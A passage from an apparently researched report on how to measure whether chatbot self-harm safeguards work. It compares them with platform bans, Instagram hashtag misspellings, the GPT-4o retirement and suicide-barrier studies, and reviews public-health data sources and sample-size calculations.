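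The same bias could make concealment from chatbots look rare. Suppose 30% of a service's distressed users stop mentioning suicide after alerts begin, and these users are a seventh as likely as the others to answer a survey. The survey would find that only about 6% had stopped. The company could report this figure in good faith and conclude that its alerts had discouraged almost nobody from mentioning suicide.

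People who have stopped using a chatbot are hard to find. Varadarajan and colleagues accepted only people who had used AI for emotional support in the past year, which excluded anyone who had stopped before then. Reddit communities about chatbots mostly attract people who still care about them, including some who are angry about a restriction, while someone who quietly switched to another service has little reason to post. Ueda and colleagues reduced this problem by describing their survey as a study of attitudes to seeking help and not mentioning AI in the invitation. Researchers studying safeguards could recruit in the same way and also ask which chatbots people have stopped using and why.

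## What happened when online services restricted people or topics

Surveys of a chatbot's users seldom include people who have quit, but researchers may find evidence of them in records of what people did before and after a restriction. Chatbot conversations are private, so most of the records available to outsiders come from older services where people post in public.

### New spellings on Instagram

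In April 2012 Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders, and users began to spell them differently. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, measured this change in 2.4 million posts from 2011 to 2014, which Chancellor and others had gathered for a 2016 study. Each post carried at least one of 17 restricted tags or one of 672 altered spellings, about 40 per tag.

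Of the posts, 51% had an altered spelling and no original tag, so anyone who counted only the original tags would have missed them. The true share missed was probably higher, because the researchers could include only the spellings they had discovered.

Some users had altered the tags before the restrictions, and online slang changes all the time, so the researchers compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the same tags. After April 2012, the share of posts with an altered spelling rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram. On Twitter it changed by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. The Twitter sample had only 4,043 posts, but that was enough to detect a rise as large as Instagram's. The restrictions therefore probably caused much of the rise on Instagram.

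The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers collected the posts in late 2014, so they could not see posts deleted earlier. If Instagram or its users had deleted more posts with the original tags than posts with altered ones, altered spellings would look more common than they were. Twitter's users also differed somewhat from Instagram's.

Newcomers drove the change. Members became less likely to use altered spellings the longer they stayed, but the overall share kept rising as new members arrived. A company that looked for rewording by following the same accounts over time would have seen people return to plain words and might have concluded that the problem was fading. Stewart and colleagues also suggest that some newcomers may have been old members who opened new accounts after Instagram banned them. If so, following accounts would miss the people whom the restriction had affected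 most.

### Self-harm tags that drew no warning

Instagram also blocked searches for the most obvious self-harm tag. In *Understanding the Language of Self-Harm on Instagram*, Moreno, Ton and colleagues (2016) searched for an altered version of that tag and examined 201 public posts. They identified ten ambiguous tags, some of them ordinary words that outsiders would not connect with self-harm. Only a third of the relevant tags brought up Instagram's content warning. Because the researchers searched where people were already avoiding the plain term, this result doesn't show how well the warnings covered self-harm posts in general.

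Search results for one popular tag grew from about 900,000 to more than 1.5 million between the researchers' two checks. The review *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* gives the study period as 150 days and describes the ambiguous tags as a way around the block. The growth is weak evidence that people used the tags this way, because a search total includes old posts and can keep rising even while people post less. This tag also covered mental illness in general, and the study had no comparison with an unrestricted topic or service.

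A later study of TikTok, *Digital mental health and hidden support*, found no platform warning on any of the self-harm posts it analyzed. About 82% of the posts' titles did not mention mental illness, and only 26% referred to the poster's own experience. The researchers suggest that indirect language may explain the missing warnings. But TikTok may also have failed to label plainly worded posts, or it may have removed them before the researchers could collect them. If it removed them, the sample would consist largely of posts that had got past TikTok's filters, and indirect language would be more common in the sample than among all the posts people tried to publish.

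### Two forums that Reddit closed

In the summer of 2015 Reddit, a site made up of forums that users run, closed one forum that mocked fat people and another devoted to racism against Black people. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, compared 22,211 users of the first and 3,347 users of the second with an equal number of other Reddit users. They matched the forum users to the comparison users on account age, comment scores and how much they had posted.

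| | Fat-shaming forum | Racist forum |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users who stopped posting on Reddit | 21.2% | 19.3% |
| Similar users who stopped posting | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Forum users who deleted their accounts | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Similar users who deleted their accounts | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| Fall in hateful words, short list | 91% | 81% |
| Fall in characteristic words, long list | 82% | 59% |

A fifth of the fat-shaming forum's users stopped posting after the ban, but judging by the comparison group, half that many would probably have stopped anyway. Reddit had other troubles that summer, including a July protest in which moderators shut down more than 2,000 forums. After the racist forum was banned, most of the users who left deleted their accounts, so counting only accounts that stopped posting would have missed most of the departures.

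The last two rows compare the forum users with the matched group. Some of the fall was almost automatic, because the lists consisted of the words most characteristic of the forums Reddit had just closed. The lists also date from before the ban, so the count would have missed any new insults users invented afterwards, much as a detector trained on last year's conversations can miss new ways of hinting at self-harm. The smaller falls on the long list are consistent with some users switching to milder words, but that list also contained terms with innocent uses, which people would have had no reason to give up.

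Users who stayed on Reddit posted about as much as the comparison group. Many became more active in other forums, but the researchers found no significant rise in hateful words there, either from the new arrivals or from existing users. Reddit had also closed copycat forums within weeks.

On this evidence the ban worked for Reddit, but Chandrasekharan and colleagues doubt that it made the internet as a whole less hateful. They found that 1,536 usernames from the fat-shaming forum also appeared on Voat, a rival site where the two groups had reassembled. Matching usernames don't prove that the users had left Reddit, or even that the same person held both accounts. Still, Reddit's own figures could not show whether the ban had reduced hate across the internet, because Reddit's count would fall by the same amount whether a hateful post moved to Voat or was never written.

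### Fewer people, almost as many posts

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two other communities from Reddit to new websites. One was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was a forum for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, which Reddit banned in November 2017. In both cases the community's leaders set up the new website and urged members to move there. The researchers collected posts from the 120 days before each restriction and the 120 days after it.

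| | Trump forum, before and after | Incel forum, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 → 38,510 | 18,088 → 2,270 |
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million → 2.67 million | 358,000 → 411,000 |
| Posts and comments per person | 37 → 69 | 20 → 181 |

The number of people fell by 52% and 87%. The number of posts hardly fell for the Trump community and rose for the incels. The researchers' main finding, that daily posting dropped by 55% and 73% of its earlier average, differs from these post counts because their estimates compare activity at the time of the move with the level that the earlier trend predicted, and leave out the 15 days on either side. The incel forum had been growing quickly, so it fell well short of its trend but still had more posts than before. Posting on the Trump site picked up in the months after the move, with a sharp rise during the protests over the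 killing of George Floyd. The archive of Reddit posts also has gaps on a few days, so the earlier totals are slightly low.

Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they give nearly opposite impressions, so a company reporting on a new safeguard could choose the more flattering one.

The average number of posts per person rose sharply after the move because casual members stayed behind, not because the ban spurred people to post more. The researchers matched usernames across the two sites and found 8,651 people from the Trump forum and 286 from the incel forum. On Reddit, these people had averaged 127 and 320 posts each, compared with 37 and 20 for all users. After the move, the typical matched user posted about 43% less in the Trump community and 31% less in the incel community.

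The researchers scored posts with an automated tool that estimates how rude or disrespectful a text is. Among matched members of the Trump forum, the share of posts scoring above a high threshold rose by about 32% after the move. Among the incels it rose by 10%, which could be chance. These figures cover only people with at least one such post both before and after the move, so they leave out anyone who started or stopped writing them.

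A typical matched member of the Trump forum probably wrote about a quarter fewer abusive posts than before, because they wrote 43% fewer posts overall while the share that was abusive rose by 32%. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from slightly different sets of people. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues do not claim to know whether a smaller but angrier community does less damage.

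They also followed each community to only one destination. After the incel forum closed, a similar Reddit forum reportedly became popular, but the totals do not include its posts. People who moved to other sites or private channels would appear to have stopped posting.

### Searching elsewhere and reading less

When researchers can't track individuals, they can sometimes use aggregate data to see where people go. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang and colleagues used Google search data to compare American states that had passed laws requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages with a weighted mix of states that had not. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48% and searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose by 24%.

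The first two figures do not cancel out, because the sites started from different levels. Suppose people made 100 searches for the complying site and 40 for the other one. The complying site would lose 51 searches and the other would gain 19, a net loss of 32. Some of the people who had made those 32 searches may have lost interest. Others may have used a virtual private network to keep visiting the complying site, which would then record one fewer visitor in Texas and one more elsewhere.

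Search data can't show whether the people looking for the second site had stopped using the first, or whether they were minors or adults who disliked showing identification. But the method doesn't depend on any one company's records or on people's willingness to answer a survey. Researchers could apply it to searches for chatbots' names when one of the chatbots introduces age checks.

Fear of being watched may also make people avoid a topic without moving to another service. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the scale of American government surveillance. Although Wikipedia had restricted nothing, views of the articles dropped suddenly, and a rising trend turned into a falling one.

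Alerts about self-harm resemble this case more than they resemble a ban, because users can still raise the subject but know that someone may find out. Penney's data are less convincing than the resemblance, though. Interest in terrorism follows the news, so a run of attacks before June 2013 or a quiet period afterwards could also have produced a change around then. Comparing these articles with others on less sensitive subjects helps only if the news would have affected both sets alike. Page views also don't identify readers, so they can't separate people who stopped reading about the subject from any who switched to another encyclopedia or hid their location.

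### When chatbots changed

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o drew the best-documented complaints of any change to a general-purpose chatbot. The model became available in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users, then restored it within days after they protested. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

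*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analyzed 61,846 posts on X that used the protesters' hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) looked more closely at 1,482 posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% of those posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and in 13% the user reported relying on it for work or other tasks. One creative professional called the model a partner in the business.

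According to Wu, the protest expanded to include a safeguard in late September 2025, when OpenAI confirmed that it was switching sensitive conversations to other models. Some users evidently noticed the change and objected to it, but a collection of protest posts can't show how many of them stopped telling ChatGPT about their distress.

The economist Albert Hirschman observed that when a service gets worse, people can leave or they can stay and complain. Both Lai and Wu draw on this distinction. A hashtag campaign to keep a model mostly collects complaints from people who want to stay. The 1,482 posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, an average of almost four each, while the service has hundreds of millions of users. One person wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini", which is at most a stated intention to switch.

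Business data could give a better measure of departures. Wu cites an estimate by the analytics firm Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024. A fall of similar size in August 2025 or February 2026 would suggest that subscribers had left. But revenue, like account activity, would not reveal users who moved only their most painful conversations elsewhere.

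The timing of the two removals creates further problems. In August the model came back so quickly that users barely had time to form new habits. In February they had two weeks to move, so comparing the days just before and after the retirement would miss anyone who left early. Developers could also still use older versions of GPT-4o, so some users may have followed the model to another company's app.

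Companion apps went through similar changes earlier. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, many users reacted as though their companion had died, according to research that Lai summarizes. After another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while others believed it existed only in that app and mourned it. This suggests that attachment can either encourage or discourage switching services. Users who value one particular character may refuse every substitute, but those who just want someone to listen can quickly find another chatbot.

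*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 and found that discussion of romantic relationships with chatbots had shifted from happy accounts of intimacy towards companies' rules, technical faults and effects on people's lives. Because the study measures what posts are about, the shift could mean that more users were unhappy with the rules or that contented users had stopped writing about their relationships. The study can't show how many people changed chatbots because of a rule.

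Those posts end in August 2025, three months before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. The closure should have made more users move than the removal of GPT-4o did, because it took away open-ended chat altogether, not just one model. But the Reddit complaints described earlier don't show how many young people went to another companion app, how many to a general-purpose chatbot, and how many back to Character.AI posing as adults. Character.AI's count of minors in open-ended chat would fall to nearly zero in all three cases.

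### From public posts to private conversations

Reddit's bans could succeed without changing anyone's mind, because a hateful post does at least some of its harm to readers, who benefit if the person posting stops. A private message about suicide doesn't harm an audience in that way, and it may be the only sign that the writer needs help, so the standard by which the bans worked for Reddit doesn't apply to chatbots.

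The habit of changing spellings probably carries over to chatbots only in part. On Instagram, an altered tag had to evade the company's filter but stay recognizable to other members, who could learn it from each other and gave slightly more likes to the more heavily altered versions. A person alone with a chatbot has no group to teach them a code, but the chatbot can often understand a hint. People who reword what they tell a chatbot are therefore more likely to be vague, present it as fiction or talk about "a friend" than to use a shared vocabulary, and a list of altered spellings would do little to find their messages.

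Switching chatbots is easier than leaving Reddit. Someone who left Reddit in protest gave up every other forum on the site, and the communities that moved together needed leaders, a new website and weeks or months of preparation. A person can switch chatbots for a single conversation without any organization, and possibly for free. People who did this would spread across different chatbots, so researchers would have no single destination to watch.

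It is harder to say whether users who move would get worse, as some members of the Trump forum did. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues connect the increase in abuse with the loss of Reddit's moderation, and chatbot users also risk moving to a service with weaker safeguards, such as some companion apps. But the Trump forum's members also moved to a site full of people who agreed with them and were angry about the same event. A lone user with a new chatbot doesn't join such a group, although a chatbot that agrees with everything might have a similar effect.

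The older cases give a rough sense of scale. Among users who would otherwise have stayed active, Reddit's two bans reduced the number still posting by about 12% and 4%. Suppose a new safeguard drove away 12% of the distressed users in the earlier worked example, and the share who spoke openly fell by 13 percentage points, from 75% to 62%, in line with the change on Instagram. True flags would fall by about 22% with no change in distress. The real effects on chatbots could be much smaller, because a helpline banner is far milder than closing a forum, or larger, because users can easily switch chatbots. But if a company reported a 20% fall in flagged conversations, these two reactions together could explain all of it.

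Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could follow people by username because posts on both sites were public, unlike chatbot conversations. Even so, they matched only about 20% of the Trump site's users and 13% of the incel site's. The studies by Wu, Lai and Chang and colleagues collected posts about chatbots and did not follow the same people from one chatbot to another. To do that, researchers would need users to agree to share their activity on several services, including any they started using only after a safeguard put them off the first.

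## How suicide-prevention research measures substitution

Following people from one online service to another is difficult. Suicide researchers have a similar problem, so they count suicides across a whole area instead of following individuals. When a city puts a barrier on a bridge, nobody can tell what happened to the people it stopped. But coroners investigate suicides across the whole city, so researchers can see whether deaths rose elsewhere as they fell at the bridge. If the barrier caused the rise, they call it substitution.

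If a restriction prevents *A* deaths a year at one place and causes *B* more elsewhere, it saves *A* − *B* lives a year, and *B*/*A* is the share substituted. *A* is fairly easy to measure, but *B* is hard because deaths elsewhere also rise and fall for unrelated reasons.

### A barrier in Toronto

Toronto built a barrier on the Bloor Street Viaduct between April 2002 and June 2003, according to a University of Bristol summary. *Effect of a barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on suicide rates* (Sinyor and Levitt, 2010) compared the nine years before construction with the four years after it. A follow-up, *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017), compared the 11 years to the end of 2003 with the next 11. The follow-up figures below are corrected for population growth.

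| Suicides per year in Toronto | 2010 study: before | After | 2017 study: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the viaduct | 9.3 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| At other bridges | 8.7 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Elsewhere, by the same means | 38.5 | 42.7 | 38.1 | 41.2 |
| All by the same means | 56.4 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 51.3 |
| All by other means | fell | | 190.8 | 160.4 |

The barrier prevented almost all deaths at the viaduct itself, where one person died in 11 years. But the 2010 study found 5.5 more deaths a year at other bridges, equal to 59% of the deaths prevented at the viaduct. Chance would rarely produce a rise that large (P = 0.01). The smaller rise elsewhere could easily have been chance, but together the two rises offset the entire reduction at the viaduct. Sinyor and Levitt concluded that a barrier may not reduce total deaths by the same method when there are comparable bridges nearby.

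The follow-up was much more favorable. Deaths at other bridges were only 0.4 a year higher than before, so deaths at all bridges fell by 47%, from 18.8 to 10.0 a year. Total deaths by the same means fell by 5.7 a year, though that could still be due to chance (P = 0.07).

### Why the counts disagreed

The count at the viaduct would have been the same whether everyone the barrier stopped survived or they all died somewhere else. The short citywide series included other places, but it covered a temporary rise. If other bridges averaged 14.2 deaths a year until mid-2007, they must have averaged about 8 from then until 2014 for the follow-up's average to be 10.0. That later average of about 8 is slightly below the level before construction.

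The follow-up's choice of years makes the barrier look slightly more effective. It counts 2002 and 2003 as "before", although construction took up much of that time and deaths at other bridges had already risen to about 14 a year. Compared with the 2010 study's baseline of 8.7, the long-run rise at other bridges is 1.3 deaths a year. That is only about a seventh of the drop in deaths at the viaduct, so the main result still holds.

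Sinyor and colleagues think news coverage helped cause the temporary rise. From 1998 to 2003, large newspapers and magazines ran 207 articles about suicide and the viaduct, many of them about the barrier's cost. Each additional article was associated with 1.1% more deaths at bridges the following year and 0.6% fewer deaths by the same means elsewhere. About twice as many people died elsewhere, so the increase and decrease in the number of deaths nearly cancel out, and coverage may have changed where people died more than how many did. But the researchers tested many such associations, and some could be due to chance.

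Four years was also too short to show whether the citywide total had changed. Even if yearly counts vary only by chance, comparing nine years with four leaves a margin of error of about nine deaths a year, roughly equal to the drop in deaths at the viaduct. An "unchanged" total was therefore consistent with either no benefit or almost the full benefit. Comparing 11 years with 11 reduces the margin to about six.

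A skeptic could still object to the follow-up because suicides by other means fell by 16%, which a barrier on one bridge can hardly explain, while suicides by the same means fell by only 10%. If whatever was reducing suicide in Toronto had affected both groups equally, suicides by the same means should have fallen by more than 10% even without a barrier. The study had no comparison city that could settle the question.

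A third Toronto study, published in 2024 and summarized in psychiatrist Gratzer's *From the Editor*, modeled quarterly suicide counts from 1998 to 2020. Deaths at bridges dropped by 49% after the barrier and did not rebound, and the researchers estimate that the barrier saved 150 lives. They estimated a 4% rise in suicides by other methods, which was too small to detect reliably and could easily be chance. But 4% of about 214 deaths a year is roughly nine a year, as many as the barrier prevented at the viaduct. The Toronto data are therefore convincing evidence that most people did not go to another bridge, but weaker evidence that they all survived.

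### The British gas supply

A larger change in British homes gave clearer evidence about substitution. From 1958, suppliers gradually replaced the poisonous gas used for cooking and heating with a safer kind. *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

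Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that from 1960 to 1971 gas suicides fell among men and women of every age group as the gas supply became safer. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor volunteer organizations could have produced this pattern. The change was visible in the national total because gas had accounted for more than two-fifths of suicides.

Kreitman also found that suicides by other means generally increased, and markedly in some groups. Figures in the review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) imply a rise of about 5% in England and Wales between 1962–63 and 1970–71, but another study in the same review puts it at 28%.

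Restricting one suicide method probably led some people to substitute another. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, found that a rise in suicides by one other method partly offset the gains among women and younger men. Among older men, suicides by that method rose only slightly, and suicides by all remaining methods fell. They conclude that a restriction's effect depends on how popular the restricted method was and whether people have alternatives they find acceptable.

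The economy may explain some of the rest. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, noted that total suicides fell in the 1960s even though unemployment was rising, contrary to earlier British experience. Suicides not involving gas had a correlation of 0.88 with unemployment from 1955 to 1980. This is only moderate evidence, because any two series that rise over the same decades will correlate, but it suggests that other suicides might have increased even if the gas supply had not changed.

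After similar changes in other countries, total suicides fell by 10% in Scotland and 18% in Switzerland but rose by 31% in the Netherlands and 34% in Belgium, according to Lim and colleagues. In Belgium, gas had accounted for only about 4% of suicides, so the change could not have reduced the total much.

In the Netherlands, other suicides rose by two and a half times as much as gas suicides fell. Substitution can therefore explain at most 40% of the rise, and the rest must have had another cause. Clarke and Mayhew argue in *Crime as Opportunity* that an unrelated rise in other suicides hid the benefit of fewer gas suicides in both Scotland and the Netherlands. The argument is weaker for Scotland, where other suicides rose by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell, so substitution could in principle explain the whole rise.

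### Barriers in other places

*Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent synthesis. It includes 17 studies that counted deaths both at a known site and at other sites. The table gives its pooled rate ratios for barriers and similar restrictions used alone. Each ratio is the yearly rate after the restriction divided by the yearly rate before it, so 1 means no change.

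| Where or how people died | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At the restricted site | 0.09 | 0.04–0.21 |
| At nearby sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.72–1.38 |
| At other sites of the same type | 0.99 | 0.76–1.29 |
| At other sites of a different or unspecified type | 1.19 | 0.90–1.58 |
| Anywhere, by the same means | 0.77 | 0.65–0.92 |
| Anywhere, by other means | 1.04 | 0.90–1.22 |
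| All suicides | 0.97 | 0.83–1.14 |

Deaths at the restricted sites fell by 91%, and there was no sign that people went to similar places instead. The fourth row, which covers different or unspecified sites, is less reassuring. Restrictions prevented roughly four deaths a year per site. The studies of different or unspecified sites began with about 12 deaths a year, so a 19% rise would mean two more deaths a year, or about half the number prevented. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of studies. The 23% fall in all deaths by the same means also makes complete substitution unlikely.

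The last row can't show whether restrictions save lives overall. The means used at these sites typically account for about 5% of suicides, so a 23% fall would lower the total by little more than 1%, which is far too small a change to detect when the margin of error is about 15%.

Too and colleagues could not adjust for population growth or existing trends. Growth would make deaths elsewhere appear to rise, so their results probably exaggerate substitution. Sinyor, a coauthor, had previously published both the best-known evidence against barriers and the evidence for them.

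An earlier meta-analysis of six studies found that deaths by the same means rose 44% at other sites but still fell 28% overall. Too and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to the first Toronto study, so four years of data from one city had shaped the international estimate of substitution for more than a decade.

Over a longer period, the expected number of deaths becomes harder to estimate, because a small error in the projected trend grows every year. Dwyer, Spittal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate*, found that after a barrier was completed in the Australian state of Victoria, deaths by the same means across the state were 65% lower than expected. But that expected number depended on projecting earlier trends almost nine years forward. As a share of all suicides, those deaths fell only from 4.6% to 3.6%, a drop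 of about a fifth.

### Counting across all substitutes

These cases support judging any safeguard by the total harm at the restricted place and at any substitutes people might use, measured over a period long enough for temporary reactions to pass.

The total should include every likely substitute, but each addition also brings in deaths that the safeguard could not have affected. If a restriction reduces one cause of death that makes up 5% of the total, researchers will see its effect most clearly by counting deaths from that cause everywhere. There is no such narrow category for a chatbot safeguard, because a user it deters could come to harm in any way. Researchers would have to narrow the population instead, for example by counting all self-harm among teenagers when an age limit applies only to them.

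How long researchers should track the figures also depends on what else is happening. If a company launches parental alerts amid lawsuits and headlines, users may react to the news as much as to the alerts, and figures from the first few months would reflect both. Waiting helps, but companies replace their models far more often than cities rebuild bridges, so after two years a researcher might be measuring the effects of several new models along with those of the original safeguard.

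### How far the comparison holds

Someone put off by a chatbot's crisis message can open a different app in seconds, which is much easier than getting to another bridge. Too and colleagues suggest that barriers work partly because people choose a site for its reputation or personal meaning, and they cite an Australian study in which more than 70% of those who died at such sites lived over five kilometers away. By Gunnell and colleagues' reasoning, substitution should be more common among chatbot users than among people stopped by barriers, because chatbot users have easy and acceptable alternatives.

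Easy access to alternatives doesn't by itself determine whether people switch methods. Alternatives to gas existed throughout Britain, but many people evidently did not use them. The usual explanation, given by Sinyor and colleagues, is that suicidal crises can be brief and people often prefer a specific means, so an obstacle at the right moment may save a life. Among chatbot safeguards, this applies best to refusals to provide dangerous information, because they obstruct access to harm, while alerts and age limits obstruct the conversation.

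Talking about suicide is not itself the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent, and it may help. A count of flagged conversations is therefore more like a count of distressed people who visit a bridge than a count of deaths there. If fewer people visit, some may be safer at home, but others may have lost the only place where someone would have stopped to talk to them.

Substitution can also be good, as when a person stops confiding in a chatbot because she has found a therapist. Researchers therefore need to know both how many people switch to each alternative and how much harm follows.

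Suppose 10,000 distressed people use a chatbot and 1% of them would go on to seriously harm themselves. A new safeguard leads 2,000 of the users, whose average risk is also 1%, to stop raising the subject. Of these, 1,000 find a person who helps, and their risk falls to 0.5%. Another 600 move to a worse chatbot and face a risk of 1.5%, while 400 tell nobody and face a risk of 2%. In total, 22 of the 2,000 would seriously harm themselves, compared with 20 without the safeguard. If 1,500 found human help, 300 changed chatbots and 200 told nobody, the total at the same risks would be 16.

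The company's count of people raising the subject falls by 20% in both cases. Even a count across every chatbot would fall by 14% in the first case, where harm increases, and by 17% in the second, where harm decreases.

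## Outcome data from outside the platform

No single chatbot company holds the records needed for a count that covers every substitute. Health agencies keep records of deaths, injuries and calls for help, but few of those records mention chatbots. The main American sources are below.

| Source | What it records | Who holds it | Usual delay | Who is missing | Link to chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
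| Death certificates | Registered deaths and their causes | States, National Center for Health Statistics | Months for provisional counts, about a year for final ones | Suicides recorded as accidents or as undetermined | None, unless researchers match names |
| National Violent Death Reporting System | Certificates plus coroners' and police findings | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | About two years | Circumstances that nobody investigated | Only if an investigator noted it |
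| Emergency visits | Diagnoses and reasons for the visit | Hospitals, states, CDC | A day for early data, often a year or more for complete files | People who never went to hospital | None, unless researchers match names |
| 988 crisis line | Calls, texts and chats, and how many counselors answered | The federal mental health agency and the nonprofit that runs the line | A month or two | People who contact nobody | Only if the line asks |
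| National surveys | Suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts that people report | Federal agencies | Seven months to over a year | People who refuse, conceal or live in institutions | Yes, if the survey asks |

### Deaths and hospital visits

The number of registered suicides doesn't fall just because users switch chatbots or choose different words. Coroners miss some suicides because they may record an accident when they can't establish that a person meant to die. But if they miss about the same share every year, the trend is still informative.

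Death certificates have no entry for chatbot use. The National Violent Death Reporting System includes short accounts of what led up to each death, which researchers could search for the names of chatbots. But the number of mentions would depend heavily on whether anyone had looked for chatbot use. Sophie Rottenberg's friend found her chatbot conversations months after she died, so an investigation that had already closed would have missed them. Suppose 5% of people who die by suicide had discussed it with a chatbot, and investigators notice one such case in ten. Chatbots would then appear in 0.5% of the files. If news coverage led investigators to notice twice as many cases, mentions would double even though the role of chatbots in these deaths had not changed.

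Emergency departments see many more cases, and most American departments send records to a federal monitoring system within about a day. However, most people who harm themselves never go to hospital, and staff don't always write down whether an injury was deliberate.

A safeguard can also increase hospital visits by working as intended. If an alert prompts a mother to take her son to hospital before he hurts himself, the count goes up. Researchers should therefore count injuries separately from visits for suicidal thoughts alone. If injuries fell while visits for suicidal thoughts alone rose, that would be a hopeful sign.

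### Why more crisis calls can be good or bad

The number of contacts a crisis line receives is the number of people in distress, times the share who contact it, times the average number of contacts each of them makes. A bad winter raises the number of people in distress. A chatbot that persuades more people to call raises the share who contact the line. Contacts per person can rise because callers found the first conversation useful, or because it didn't help and they tried again.

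A fall is just as ambiguous. People may need the line less, or they may be confiding in a chatbot instead.

The effect of referrals would also be hard to see in the total number of contacts to 988. The line receives more than half a million contacts a month, or more than 115,000 a week. If a fifth of the 12,000 weekly callers in the earlier referral example contacted 988, they would add 2,400 contacts a week, about 2% of the total. A holiday or a celebrity's death could easily hide an increase of that size.

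A crisis service could give each chatbot company its own web link or text keyword to identify the people its chatbot refers. Counselors could also ask new callers how they heard of the line, after dealing with the emergency. Neither method would show how many people saw the referral and didn't act on it, so the company would have to supply the number of users who saw it.

### One question on a national survey

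Surveys can reach people who contact neither a hospital nor a crisis line. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health has interviewed about 70,000 Americans aged 12 and over each year. In 2023, 5% of adults reported having seriously considered suicide in the past year. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which high school students fill in every other year, 20% of students reported the same.

These surveys could also estimate the share of distressed people who raise their distress on a particular service. In a survey of 50,000 adults, about 2,500 would report suicidal thoughts. Researchers could ask them whether they had told a chatbot, and which one, and estimate a 30% share to within about two percentage points, or perhaps three after allowing for how the survey samples households. They could easily detect the fall from 40% to 30% in the earlier worked example.

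Adding such a question to an existing survey would cost much less than a new study. It would still miss people who hide suicidal thoughts from both interviewers and chatbots, and it would be more useful if it were in the survey before a major safeguard began.

### How many people a study would need

Suppose researchers compare people who have a safeguard with an equal number who don't. They want an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in harm, using the usual 5% significance level. If *p*₁ is the yearly rate without the safeguard and *p*₂ the rate with it, each group needs

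*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people followed for a year. The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, two numbers set by the significance level and the 80% chance. For suicide, *p*₁ is 14 per 100,000 and *p*₂ is 13.3, which gives about 44 million people per group. Around 6,100 people would die in one group and 5,800 in the other.

| Outcome | Yearly rate | Basis for the rate | People per group to detect a 5% fall | To detect a 20% fall |
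|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, all Americans | 14 per 100,000 | Official rate | 44 million | 2.5 million |
| Suicide, ages 15 to 19 | 10 per 100,000 | Official rate, rounded | 61 million | 3.5 million |
| Suicide, users flagged before the safeguard | 140 per 100,000 | Assumed to be ten times the general rate | 4.4 million | 250,000 |
| Emergency visits for self-harm, ages 10 to 24 | 350 per 100,000 | CDC estimate for 2020, rounded | 1.7 million | 100,000 |
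| Hospital-treated self-harm, users flagged before the safeguard | 2% | Assumed | 300,000 | 17,000 |
| Serious suicidal thoughts, adults | 5% | 2023 survey | 116,000 | 6,700 |
| Serious suicidal thoughts, high school students | 20% | 2023 survey | 25,000 | 1,400 |

The figure of 14 suicides per 100,000 people is well supported. The age-adjusted American suicide rate stayed between 13.5 and 14.2 from 2018 to 2023, and provisional figures for 2024 were slightly lower than for 2023. No American study of teenage suicides could detect a 5% reduction within a year, because its two groups would need 122 million people aged 15 to 19 and the country has about 22 million.

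These numbers apply only if the safeguard lowers the rate by 5% across the whole group. But a safeguard mostly affects people who would have mentioned their distress on that service. If those people account for a tenth of suicides and the safeguard prevents 5% of their deaths, total suicides fall by only 0.5%. Detecting a drop that small would take about 4.5 billion people per group.

Comparing national totals from one year to the next doesn't solve the problem. With around 49,000 suicides a year, a fall of about 2% would stand out from chance. But the rate fell by 3% in 2020 and rose by 4% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a 2% change could have many causes.

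Studying people whom the detector flagged before the safeguard began is much more practical, because a far larger share of them will come to harm. It also prevents the safeguard from changing who is in the study, since someone who stops mentioning suicide after alerts begin stays in the group, and any hospital visit they make still counts.

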